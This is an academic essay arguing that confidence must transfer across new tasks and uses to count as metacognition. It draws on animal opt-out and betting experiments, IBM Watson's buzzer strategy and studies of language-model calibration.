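# Domain-general transfer of confidence as a criterion for metacognition

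## Why a confidence score alone is not enough for metacognition

Metacognition is monitoring or evaluating one's own cognitive states or performance, and the result often guides behavior. Psychologists first studied it in people, especially learners. For example, a student who can tell which chapters still need work has good metacognition about them. Researchers have since looked for it in dolphins, monkeys and rats, and from about 2023 in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Much of this research measures confidence, a system's estimate of how likely its own answer or decision is to be correct.

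Many simple systems produce something that fits that definition of confidence, so confidence alone is a poor marker of metacognition. One proposed fix is to also require that the confidence transfer, without retraining, to new tasks and new uses. This criterion draws on generalization tests in animal research and on arguments that confidence about different tasks has to be comparable, and no single paper founded it.

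### Doing a task and judging one's performance on it

A first-order task is the task itself, such as identifying a picture or answering a question, and a metacognitive judgment is a judgment about one's own performance on it. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) gives the example of a student revising for a psychology exam. Recalling the material is the first-order task, and judging whether one knows it well enough is metacognition. This judgment matters because a student who wrongly thinks the material is secure may stop studying and go out with friends. A student can have either ability without the other. For example, a student who knows the material well may leave the exam with no idea which answers to trust.

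The same split applies to a language model answering a multiple-choice question. Picking option B is the first-order task, while estimating how likely B is to be right concerns the model's own performance. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's confidence therefore carried information about its errors, though it overstated how often the model was right.

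Uncertainty is not automatically metacognitive. A person can be nearly certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, and that certainty is about the sun. Fleming reserves the word "confidence" for belief in the success of one's own decisions or actions, and shows how it can arise from uncertainty about the world. An observer glimpses a faint striped patch and has to say whether it tilts clockwise or counterclockwise of a reference line. The glimpse X is noisy, so it leaves a spread of possible orientations s:

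p(s | X) ∝ p(X | s) p(s)

The probability of each orientation is proportional to how well it explains the glimpse, multiplied by how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose the probabilities on the clockwise side of the line add up to 80%. If the observer answers "clockwise", that 80% is also the probability that the answer is right, so the same number describes both the patch and the observer's own decision.

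In a simple task, getting from the evidence behind a decision to confidence in that decision takes almost no extra processing. It takes more when noise is added after the decision, when new evidence arrives late, or when beliefs about one's own abilities matter (people who know their eyesight is poor should be less confident in what they saw). Because the step is so easy in simple tasks, a confidence score alone is not enough to show metacognition.

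### Three forms of confidence

People usually report their confidence by marking it on a scale or saying which of two decisions they feel surer about. Language models can do something similar by writing "I'm 70% sure" after an answer.

Animals have to show confidence through their behavior. Fleming's 2014 *Scientific American* article *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes a well-known case. The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to swim to one lever for a low-pitched sound and another for a high-pitched one, rewarding each correct answer with a fish. Some sounds were hard to tell apart. Smith then added a third lever that brought up an easier trial, and Natua learned to press it only when the sound was difficult. Researchers call this an opt-out response. In other experiments, macaques bet on their answers, choosing a risky option with a bigger treat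 more often when they were right. Rats signal confidence by how long they are willing to wait for food.

Confidence can also be measured from internal states. In an experiment that Fleming reviews, Kiani and Shadlen recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that were judging the direction of motion. The monkeys tended to opt out when the activity was intermediate, favoring neither answer strongly, and variation in the firing predicted the choice even when the stimulus stayed the same. In a language model, the easiest measure is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or symbol, such as A, B, C and D in the multiple-choice question above. For an open question, a researcher can let the model answer, ask it separately whether that answer is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that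 predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.

A model's stated confidence can disagree with the confidence read from its word probabilities. According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that the word probabilities better separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model may therefore have a better internal estimate than the one it states.

### The triviality objection

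An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into categories. It computes a score for each label, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The output might be 0.93 for "tabby cat", 0.04 for "lynx" and tiny amounts for everything else, so the program picks "tabby cat". By the same reasoning as with the striped patch, 0.93 is an estimate of the probability that this choice is correct.

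*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) reports on the uncertainty estimates of 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The researchers consulted Rakefet Ackerman, who studies metacognition, about how her field evaluates people. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes work that takes a language model's highest softmax probability as its confidence and scores it with a measure that psychologists devised for human metacognition.

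If an uncertainty estimate that tracks accuracy were enough for metacognition, a large share of those 523 classifiers would qualify, along with many spam filters and speech recognizers. The term would then no longer identify whatever sets the revising student apart.

The closest published version of this objection concerns introspection. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues against a "lightweight" account on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behavior. She objects that many systems that clearly do not introspect have this kind of functional self-monitoring, so calling it introspection is "trivializing". She thinks genuine introspection requires a subject that persists over time and cannot be mistaken about whose state it is reporting. A system whose confidence transfers across all domains could still fail both conditions. But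 metacognition researchers can use her more general point that a definition explains nothing if nearly everything satisfies it.

One could hold that metacognition comes in degrees and that its lowest degree is common. Liu and colleagues find no clear definition of the term for language models and deliberately adopt a broad one, which is reasonable for a survey of a young field. But a hospital that knows only that a system meets a low standard for metacognition still can't tell whether the system will notice its own mistakes on cases unlike those it has seen.

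Fleming's distinction does not settle the matter either. He writes that sensitivity to uncertainty is central to first-order computation, "but alone it is not evidence for metacognition", which he says requires an estimate about the system's own decision. But the classifier's 0.93 can be read as such an estimate. Fleming concedes that in constrained tasks confidence may be only a minor transformation of uncertainty about the world, and that the opt-out task is often ambiguous for this reason. A monkey that declines a hard trial may be responding to weak evidence about the moving dots or to a sense that it would probably get the answer wrong, and in that one task both lead to the same behavior.

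### Watson and its buzzer

IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer that beat two human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a good example because its confidence was useful and its workings are public. Contestants on the show buzz for the right to answer. They gain the value of the clue if they are right and lose it if they are wrong, so buzzing on every clue is a bad strategy. In Scientific American, Fleming wrote that Watson relied on a skill very similar to human self-knowledge, since it rated its confidence in its answers and used the rating to decide whether to buzz. He offered it as an example of how computers may embody "a form of metacognition".

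The engineers' account is more prosaic. For each candidate answer, as Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, explain, hundreds of algorithms scored different kinds of evidence, such as whether the dates fitted or whether the candidate was the right type of thing. Watson multiplied each score by a weight and added the results into a total, E. It then converted the total into a confidence:

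confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of zero gives 50%, and larger totals give figures closer to 100%. IBM's team fitted the weights to 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers.

By default Watson buzzed when its confidence passed a threshold near 50%. With confidence p and a clue worth D dollars, buzzing and answering gains pD − (1 − p)D = (2p − 1)D on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Near the end of a game, the best threshold could change a lot. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes a final $800 clue with Watson on $28,000 and its rivals on $13,500 and $12,800. The best threshold there was zero, because a wrong answer would have left Watson no worse off than not buzzing. In another late position, the best threshold jumped from 0.12 to 0.65 as Watson's score crossed that of the leading human.

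*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) compares systems by how often they are right on the questions they are most confident about. A system that gets 40% of all questions right but has perfect confidence would get 80% right if it answered only the half it was most confident about. With meaningless confidence, it would stay at 40% however selective it was. An early comparison system used search-engine scores as its confidence, and its accuracy hardly improved when it answered fewer questions. Although it had a score for every answer, the scores were close to useless for choosing when to answer. By 2010, Watson chose to attempt 70% of questions and got about 85% of those right, but it was still slightly overconfident around the 50% mark, where the decision to buzz was closest.

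Watson's confidence was informative and changed what Watson did, a standard the search-engine system did not meet. The transfer criterion is meant to determine whether this makes Watson metacognitive or only shows that IBM had fitted a good formula to one game.

### The proposed remedy

The criterion requires a system's confidence signal to stay informative on tasks and decisions outside its training, meaning that the signal is still higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. A new task might be answering medical questions when the system learned its confidence on trivia. A new decision might be choosing which of two questions to attempt when the system has only used its confidence to decide when to buzz in.

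A confidence score tied to one task may reflect features of that task and little about the system's own reliability. For example, a classifier could learn to give blurry photographs low scores. This would look like knowing when it is likely to be wrong, but the rule would not help with sharp pictures of unfamiliar animals. Transfer to new tasks is an attractive criterion because such explanations are harder to sustain if confidence still tracks accuracy when the old cues are gone. The new task might still share a cue with the old one, so how much the tasks differ matters a great deal.

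Watson's confidence might not have transferred to other domains, because it depended on weights fitted to *Jeopardy!* clues. Even within the game, Watson needed separate models for different classes of question, because evidence that was crucial for a factual clue might be of little use on a puzzle. When IBM tried the system on questions from TREC, a research competition with simpler questions, Ferrucci and colleagues trained a new ranking model on TREC questions, which also changed how much each kind of evidence counted towards confidence. Accuracy rose from about 35% to over 60%, though part of the gain may have come from components that the team borrowed from older TREC systems. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether Watson's original confidence, with its *Jeopardy!* weights unchanged, would have separated right answers from wrong ones on TREC, as the criterion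 requires.

Watson does better with decisions, though only up to a point. Its confidence was an estimated probability of being right, so the strategy program could combine it with any set of stakes. At 40% confidence, Watson could buzz in one position and stay silent in another, without anyone refitting the confidence for each position. But IBM's engineers had written the program that calculated the thresholds, and every decision to buzz was made within the game they had built it for.

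People infer their confidence partly from cues that can mislead them. Fleming notes, for example, that a larger font makes people more confident that they will remember a word but doesn't help them remember it. A criterion that excluded every system whose confidence has task-specific quirks would therefore exclude people too. Confidence has to stay informative across tasks, but it can become somewhat less informative.

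Researchers have run relevant tests on animals, people and language models. An experimenter can train an animal to use an opt-out response or a bet on one task, then change the task. People can rate their confidence about almost anything, so researchers can test whether those who monitor their vision well also monitor their memory well and, separately, whether one mechanism serves both. For language models, the question is newer and the answers are less settled. Steyvers and Peters expect the question to become more urgent as the models move into many kinds of work, and they cite the models' metacognitive failures in medical reasoning as an early warning.

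## What has to transfer, and to what

The criterion requires confidence to carry over to new tasks and new uses without retraining, which is too loose to test. A tester has to decide what should carry over, how different the new situation must be, and how much adjustment to allow. The philosopher Nicholas Shea and the neuroscientist Chris Frith give a reason to expect confidence to carry over, based on what a mind needs to weigh different kinds of information together.

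### Why confidence would need a common format

*The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (Shea and Frith, 2019) starts from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialized systems for jobs such as seeing, reaching and remembering. Information becomes conscious when one of these systems broadcasts it to a shared workspace, where reasoning, planning and speech can all use it.

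One of their examples is deciding whether to shake someone's hand. One system estimates how physically easy the handshake would be, while another infers whether the other person expects one. Each system represents many possibilities internally but broadcasts only a summary, such as its best guess. The two summaries may favor different actions, so the brain has to weigh them against each other.

The best way to weigh conflicting information is by its reliability. Suppose sight places a cup 10 centimeters away and touch places it 13 centimeters away, and touch is noisier, with a variance of 2 against 1 for sight. Dividing each estimate by its variance gives the more reliable sense more influence:

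(10/1 + 13/2) / (1/1 + 1/2) = 11 centimeters

The combined estimate is closer to the visual one. According to the studies that Shea and Frith review, the brain combines information from different senses in this way, optimally or nearly so.

Sight and touch can both measure distance in centimeters, but a visual impression and a memory have no such unit in common. They need a common metric, and Shea and Frith suggest that confidence supplies it. Their illustration is the standard score from statistics:

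z = (X − μ) / σ

Here X is a signal, μ is its average and σ is how much it usually varies. A visual signal 6 units above its average, with a σ of 2, has a z of 3. A memory signal 40 units above its average, with a σ of 50, has a z of 0.8. The memory signal is further above its average in raw units, but the visual signal stands out more from its own noise. Calculating z requires information about how noisy each system is, so the common currency depends on the brain tracking its own reliability.

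Shea and Frith conclude that everything in the workspace should come with a confidence estimate or something similar. In their example, a man in a shop sees a candy bar and remembers that his nephew likes candy but is allergic to nuts. He has low confidence that the bar is nut-free and high confidence that he would regret an allergic reaction, so he doesn't buy it. To decide, he has to weigh a belief about a product against a prediction about his own feelings.

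The reasoning came from work on groups. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, pointed out that one person's brain has no direct access to how reliable another person's perception is. So two people judging something together do better if they say how sure they are and give more weight to the surer person's judgment. The 2019 paper applies the same reasoning to the systems inside one person's head.

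In one study that Shea and Frith cite, people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy on a visual task when they also had to manipulate unrelated items in their heads, but not when they only had to remember the items. This makes sense if confidence is in the workspace, where the manipulation happens. But mental load affects performance in many ways, and Shea and Frith admit that the prediction is not very specific.

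### How far the argument goes

Visual neurons can encode how likely it is that a patch of dots is moving in each of 360 directions. Shea and Frith say that this code doesn't represent confidence, because the probabilities are about the dots.

Fleming distinguishes uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own decisions, and it is this confidence that has to transfer. It has the same form whatever the subject. It can be the probability that one is right to date Shakespeare's birth to the 1560s, or the probability that one's shot will score a goal. A system that is good at estimating directions of motion and later turns out to be good at estimating dates has versatile first-order ability, but its confidence might still be useless.

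The average firing rate of a group of neurons might represent the length of a line, while the variation across the group carries information about how reliable that estimate is. Shea and colleagues count the variation as a metacognitive representation if the brain also uses it to control how much the estimate influences the rest of cognition. Their definition doesn't require the same signal to play any role in memory or arithmetic, so a brain that tracked reliability only for the lengths of lines would have a little metacognition but fail any test of transfer.

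The functional argument also doesn't show that metacognition requires transferable confidence. It gives a good reason to expect comparable confidence in a mind that combines many kinds of information, but Shea and Frith say that a system could reason and make decisions without tracking reliability at all, only less well. They also find confidence signals outside the workspace, in unconscious processing, where nothing in their argument implies that the signals are comparable across tasks.

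Shea and Frith leave open whether one mechanism assigns confidence to everything or each specialized system assigns its own. Their argument requires a common currency for confidence, which several systems could share. They suggest an experiment that uses feedback from brain recordings to train people to produce the pattern of brain activity that goes with low confidence. If this training also made people less inclined to accept intuitive but wrong answers to a verbal problem, the mechanism that assigns confidence would be domain-general.

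### Two meanings of "domain-general"

"Domain-general metacognition" can mean that metacognitive abilities are correlated, so that people who are good at judging their own vision also tend to be good at judging their own memory. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) takes its title from intelligence research, where the g factor is a general ability that would explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The phrase can also mean that there is a shared confidence mechanism. *Intention offloading* defines the domain-general view this way, with people using a shared signal to evaluate their performance on different types of task.

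Abilities can be correlated without sharing a mechanism. Suppose Anna and Ben each have two separate monitors, one for vision and one for memory. Ben is exhausted and Anna is not, so both of her monitors work better than his. In a large group of people who differed in this way, those who monitored vision well would also tend to monitor memory well, but only because exhaustion affects both monitors. Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) note in *Thinking about thinking* that even metacognitive abilities that correlate can be associated with different patterns of brain structure.

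A shared mechanism can also exist without correlated abilities. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a single monitor that serves both vision and memory, but each task adds its own noise when they turn the monitor's signal into a rating. Anna's ratings are noisy for vision and Ben's are noisy for memory, so Ben does better on vision and Anna does better on memory. In a group of people like them, the correlation between the two abilities could be zero or even negative. If everyone had an equally good monitor and equally little noise, there would be no differences between people to correlate.

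The transfer criterion applies to one system at a time, so a correlation across a group can't by itself show that any particular person, monkey or language model passes. A shared mechanism is closer to what the criterion is meant to detect, but a pass doesn't prove that one exists. If Anna had separately developed two good monitors, one for vision and one for memory, her confidence would be informative on a vision test and then on a memory test, and an experimenter could mistake this for transfer. So it matters whether the system had a chance to learn to monitor itself in the second domain before the test.

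### Four possible architectures

*Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* (Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sets out four ways the monitoring of different tasks could be organized.

Under strong domain generality, a single metacognitive module monitors every domain. The self-consistency model is one theory of how this could work. A person draws several samples from whatever evidence or memories bear on a question, and is more confident when the samples agree. The samples for a face and for a historical date would be completely different, but the same process could check each set for agreement.

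Under weak domain generality, each domain has its own module, but the modules share some processes in some situations. For example, people may base their confidence partly on how quickly they answered. This process could work for decisions about both pictures and words, but it would not help in tasks where speed is only weakly related to accuracy. Under domain specificity, the modules share no processes.

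The remaining architecture is spurious domain generality. Here too the modules are separate, but a factor such as mood, attention or working memory affects first-order performance in every domain, which in turn affects the measures of metacognition. Anna and Ben's two separate monitors were an example. To rule it out, experimenters have to separate how well people judge their performance from how well they perform.

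Mazancieux and colleagues think weak generality is probably a range of architectures between the strong and specific extremes. They read the evidence on people as favoring weak generality and find no evidence for strong generality. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that a brain may need both general and specific representations, including a common currency for comparing arbitrary decisions. The architecture also need not match the anatomy, since several brain regions could carry out the same calculation for different tasks.

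If the weak version is right, people should pass some transfer tests and fail others. A person who bases confidence on answering speed could have informative confidence on ten different quick-decision tasks, which all share that cue, but not on an untimed essay. To learn about the architecture, a tester therefore needs new tasks that differ in structure as well as subject.

### New content, new tasks and new uses

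Transfer tests have an earlier use in research on perception. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, asked how to tell whether perception really works by Bayesian inference, which combines evidence with prior expectations in the mathematically ideal way. Near-ideal performance is only weak evidence for this, because a very different process can perform equally well. As stronger tests, they proposed "transfer criteria", which check whether the observer can handle new tasks in a familiar environment, or familiar tasks in a new one, without learning. Mazancieux and colleagues borrow this idea to propose a test of "metacognitive transfer", which would check whether some feature of a person's metacognition in perception predicts the same feature in memory.

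For confidence, the mildest change is a new subject with the same kind of task. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) ran tests partly of this kind in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) two language models to state their confidence on general knowledge, math and trivia, then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions.

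A new first-order task changes what the system has to do, for example from remembering facts to reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes models trained to judge their own knowledge only on trivia questions from TriviaQA. At all three model sizes, their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions that require reasoning, even though the training did not include those questions. The paper calls this evidence of transfer but warns against treating self-knowledge about facts and about reasoning as equivalent.

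New content and a new task are hard to separate, since science questions also differ from trivia in subject. It is more useful to ask how far apart two domains are, and the answer can depend on the direction of transfer. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes a classifier trained on the reasoning that language models wrote while judging their confidence on one set of questions, then tested on other sets. On the set it was trained on, the classifier scored between 0.62 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between two sets of math problems, it scored 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other. Training on the factual set SQuAD and testing on the legal set LegalBench gave 0.67, but the reverse gave only 0.51. Between math and factual recall, the classifier scored at chance, a failure that a test using only the math sets would have missed.

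The third kind of change is a new use of the same confidence. A system that has only rated its answers might now have to bet on them, decline to answer, or say which of two answers it is surer of. If it has an estimate p of the probability that an answer is right, simple rules cover all of these:

- To rate the answer, report p.
- To bet, when a right answer wins G and a wrong one loses L, accept if p is greater than L/(G + L).
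- To decline, when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, take a sure reward s if p is less than s.
- To compare two answers, choose the one with the larger p.

If p is 0.7, the system should accept a bet that wins 1 or loses 2, because the threshold is 0.67, and refuse one that wins 1 or loses 3, because the threshold is 0.75.

Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, explain this flexibility with the example of someone looking for a bicycle at a crowded parking station. One strategy is to work out how likely the bicycle is to be in each place z, given what one sees and remembers (x), and then to choose the action a with the highest expected value:

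value of a = Σ U(a, z) P(z | x)

U(a, z) is how good action a is if the bicycle is at z. If a car blocks the way to the right, U changes but the probabilities P stay the same, so the person can choose a new route immediately. The person could instead learn a direct link from the view of the station to a turn, without estimating probabilities. This can work just as well on ordinary days, but the person has to learn a new link when the car appears.

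The same reasoning applies to confidence, with "my answer is right" in place of the bicycle's location. A monkey that has learned to press the opt-out button for faint pictures may have no estimate p, only a link from faintness to the button. That link won't help it choose if the experimenter replaces the button with a bet. Requiring a new use is therefore a good test of whether the monkey has a confidence estimate at all, even when the pictures stay the same.

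### What "without retraining" allows

The strictest reading allows no learning in the new situation. Maloney and Mamassian's phrase "without learning" implies this, and the ARC-Challenge test followed it. This reading still allows training the confidence signal beforehand on other tasks. In a strict test of a language model, the tester should fix the model, the method of reading its confidence and any thresholds in advance, and give the model no feedback on whether its new answers are right.

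It is harder to be strict with animals. They can't read instructions, so they have to learn what a new lever does, and in the process they can also learn which pictures tend to be hard. Language models raise a different problem. A model's confidence training may not have included medical questions, but its pretraining probably included a great deal of medical text.

A looser reading permits a one-parameter rescaling. The tester takes some questions from the new domain, checks the answers, and fits a single number T that makes the system's confidence more or less extreme everywhere:

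new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E/T)), where E = ln(p / (1 − p))

With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes about 81%, and 80% becomes about 67%. This can correct an overconfident system in the new domain. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't help confidence separate right answers from wrong ones if it didn't already. But the tester used the right answers to some of the new questions to choose T, and a hospital that adopts the system might not have any.

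Some tests go further and allow a few examples, so that the system itself can adapt. Success then shows that the system learns quickly, which is useful but is much weaker evidence that it meets the criterion. Koblinger and colleagues note that a deep neural network trained extensively on some tasks can reach top performance on a related task after very little training, even if it has no representation of uncertainty. The new training replaces only its last layer or last few layers. A network might learn to produce confidence scores in a new domain the same way, with hardly any of its old confidence behavior carrying over.

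I would treat these as three different results, since a pass with fifty labeled examples says little about what would have happened with none.

### Ranking answers and getting the level right

Two properties of confidence, discrimination and calibration, can transfer separately. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, which was about 78% for GPT-3.5. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

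Steyvers and colleagues found a case where discrimination improved but calibration worsened. They tested a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in the training. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73, so the model's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But it also raised ECE from 0.10 to 0.18, so that confidence matched the model's actual accuracy less closely. Whether confidence transferred better after fine-tuning therefore depends on which measure is used.

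Another of their experiments shows why this can happen. To make the training data, they asked the model each question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that degree of consistency were right, and trained the model to state that accuracy. For comparison, they trained other copies to state the raw consistency. On the general knowledge questions, the ECE was 0.05 after training on accuracy and 0.31 after training on raw consistency, but the AUROC hardly differed, at 0.68 and 0.65. Converting consistency to accuracy had mostly corrected the overall level of confidence, and the consistency scores already contained the ranking.

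Ranking is the part that the criterion can't do without, because no rescaling of p will rescue a system that is as confident when wrong as when right. Whether level matters as well depends on the use:

| Use of confidence | What has to carry over |
|---|---|
| Declining the least certain fifth of the questions | Ranking |
| Choosing the surer of two answers in one domain | Ranking |
| Accepting or refusing a bet at given stakes | Ranking, and level near the threshold |
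| Telling a user "I'm 80% sure" | Ranking and level |
| Choosing the surer of two answers from different domains | Ranking across both domains together |

Shea and Frith's argument is about the last row, and good ranking within each domain doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a system's confidence runs from 90% to 99% on trivia and from 60% to 80% on medicine. In both domains its right answers usually get the higher figures, but it gets only 60% of the trivia right and 85% of the medicine. If it chooses between a trivia answer and a medical one by confidence, it will always pick the trivia answer, which is usually less likely to be right. A tester could fix this by fitting one scale for trivia and another for medicine, but then the common currency would come from the tester rather than the system.

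## Testing animals on tasks they were not trained for

Animal researchers used transfer as a test long before anyone applied it to language models. They needed it because a monkey can't tell them whether it declined a trial out of doubt or because it had learned to avoid that picture.

### The opt-out design

In an opt-out experiment, an animal does a first-order task of varying difficulty and can decline a trial. A right answer earns a large reward, a wrong one earns nothing and often brings a time-out, and declining earns a reward in between. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, gave monkeys two food pellets for a right answer and one for opting out. If p is the monkey's chance of being right, answering earns 2p pellets on average, so opting out earns more whenever p is below one half. Each trial had four possible answers,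 so a guess earned half a pellet on average. A monkey that opted out instead of guessing could double its food on those trials and avoid the time-outs that followed errors.

Experimenters look for an animal that opts out more often as the trials get harder, and that is more accurate on trials it chose to take than on trials where it had no choice. Suppose a monkey knows the answer on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses among four answers on the rest. Without an opt-out, it gets about 70 right. If it opts out of the 40 guesses, it gets all 60 remaining trials right.

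The experiment with the dolphin Natua showed the first pattern. One paddle was correct for a tone of 2100 hertz, another was correct for any lower tone, down to 1200 hertz, and a third let Natua opt out. Natua rarely opted out when the tone was very low, but did so more often as the pitch approached 2100 hertz.

### What the animal may have learned instead

In that experiment, pitch and difficulty went together, as Hampton (2009) points out in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. Natua may have learned that tones just below 2100 hertz rarely earned a fish, and so avoided them. This would require a memory of which tones had earned a fish, but not a sense of being unsure.

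A new task can help show whether an animal is responding to its own uncertainty or avoiding particular stimuli. Hampton suggests testing the dolphin Natua on a new range, where it would have to distinguish a 3100-hertz tone from tones between 2200 and 3099 hertz. If Natua had learned to use the third paddle when unsure, it should immediately use it for tones just below 3100 hertz. If it had instead learned to avoid particular tones, it would have to find out by trial and error which of the new ones led to poor rewards.

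Hampton sets four conditions for a laboratory demonstration of metacognition:

1. The animal does something that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency.
2. Its accuracy or efficiency varies.
3. It also does something else from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or control, such as skipping a question.
4. The experimenter shows that the two behaviors are correlated, ideally by controlling what the animal knows.

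These conditions are deliberately broad. Natua meets them, as do some monkeys and rats, and IBM's Watson would too. Hampton brings in transfer only after setting out the four conditions, when he asks what information the animal was using.

Hampton distinguishes public information from private information. If you are a psychologist and a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes without searching your memory, and your friend could have predicted this equally well. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and nobody else can do that for you. Hampton thinks public information may explain most or all of the animal results, and he describes three ways it could.

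Hampton lists four explanations for why an animal opts out of a test. The animal may respond to cues in its environment, such as pitch. It may respond to its own behavior, for example by learning that long hesitation usually comes before an error. The possible responses may also compete, so that when no answer attracts the animal strongly, it is slow to choose and may press the opt-out button by default. Experimenters can rule out competition by offering the opt-out before or after the test, and offering it before the test also removes hesitation over the answer as a cue. A transfer test can rule out environmental cues, but only the ones that the experimenter changed. The fourth explanation is introspection, which Hampton thinks researchers can probably establish only by eliminating the others.

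### Transfer in rhesus monkeys

Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, tested four monkeys that could already use an "uncertain" response to opt out of a trial. Without further training, they added this response to two tasks that the monkeys knew but had not been able to opt out of before. In one, an animal learns by trial and error which of two stimuli earns a reward, so it can only guess at first. The other was a matching task with mirror images, which are easy to confuse. The monkeys used the uncertain response significantly less on trials where they might have known the answer.

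In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006), monkeys bet a large or small number of video tokens after each answer, before learning whether it was right. They could later exchange tokens for food. In the version that Ferrigno et al. (2019) describe, a large bet won or lost three tokens and a small one always earned one. If the monkey is right with probability p, a large bet gains 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average, which is more than the small bet earns only when p is above two thirds.

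Kornell and colleagues trained rhesus macaques to bet on perceptual tasks, and the monkeys immediately transferred the skill to a new perceptual task and to a memory task. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory task, in which a monkey saw six pictures, tried to find the one that reappeared in a set of nine, and then chose a high-confidence or low-confidence icon. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after errors. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

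In an experiment published in 2001, Hampton had monkeys choose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between a test for a favorite food and a less appealing food that was certain. The test wasn't on the screen yet, so the monkey couldn't hesitate over the possible answers. The pictures changed every day. On some trials Hampton showed no picture, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer waits. Hampton tentatively concludes that, of the studies he reviews, this one leaves the fewest alternatives to introspection.

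A monkey can also learn during the transfer test itself if every answer brings a reward or a penalty. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, therefore delayed the feedback. Humans and monkeys moved between quite different opt-out tasks and received their results, in a rearranged order, only after finishing a whole block of trials, so a monkey couldn't connect a time-out with the picture that had caused it. The monkeys still used the opt-out adaptively, and their pattern of responses was very similar to the humans'. In an earlier experiment without a change of task, *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues deferred feedback in the same way, but only one of their two monkeys used the opt-out independently of feedback.

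### Six tasks in a row

The most detailed evidence comes from Brown, who was Hampton's student. She first trained twelve male rhesus monkeys to pick out a circle of a certain size from three others that were slightly larger or smaller. Six of the monkeys had already taken part in a different metacognition experiment. The task had five levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, all four circles were identical, so the monkeys could only guess.

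Brown then added an opt-out button. Eight monkeys learned to use it more often on the hardest trials than on the easiest, by at least 30 percentage points. The other four never did, and she dropped them from the study, so the later results cover only monkeys that had learned the response.

For each new perceptual task, the monkeys first practiced without the button until they got at least 85% of the easiest trials right. Brown then introduced the button and analyzed only the first session. Afterwards the monkeys practiced with the button on that task too, until they used it well, before moving on to the next one. The memory tasks followed a similar plan. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four pictures and, after a delay of up to 48 seconds, had to pick it out from all four.

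| Task | Monkeys | Did they opt out more on harder trials? | Were they more accurate when they chose to take the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (training) | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness | 8 | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| Length of an arc | 7 | Partly | Not significantly |
| Rotation of a dot pattern | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Memory, button shown with the test | 7 | Yes | Not quite significantly |
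| Memory, button shown before the test | 6 | Mostly | Not significantly |

As a group, the monkeys failed the first transfer test. On the brightness task they opted out of 69% of the trials that allowed it, compared with about 40% on the size task, and two monkeys opted out every time. The remaining monkeys opted out significantly more on harder trials. On the arc task, the monkeys opted out more on the hardest trials than on the easiest, but the trend across all five levels fell just short of significance. The monkeys showed clear transfer only on their third new task.

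If an animal always opts out, we can't tell which trials it finds harder. Its confidence might rank the trials perfectly while its threshold for answering is far too high. One monkey kept declining everything, so after any session in which he declined more than 70% of the trials, Brown doubled the number of touches he needed to collect the sure pellet. This is similar to rescaling a language model's confidence with a single number, since it changes how often the monkey opts out without telling him which trials to decline.

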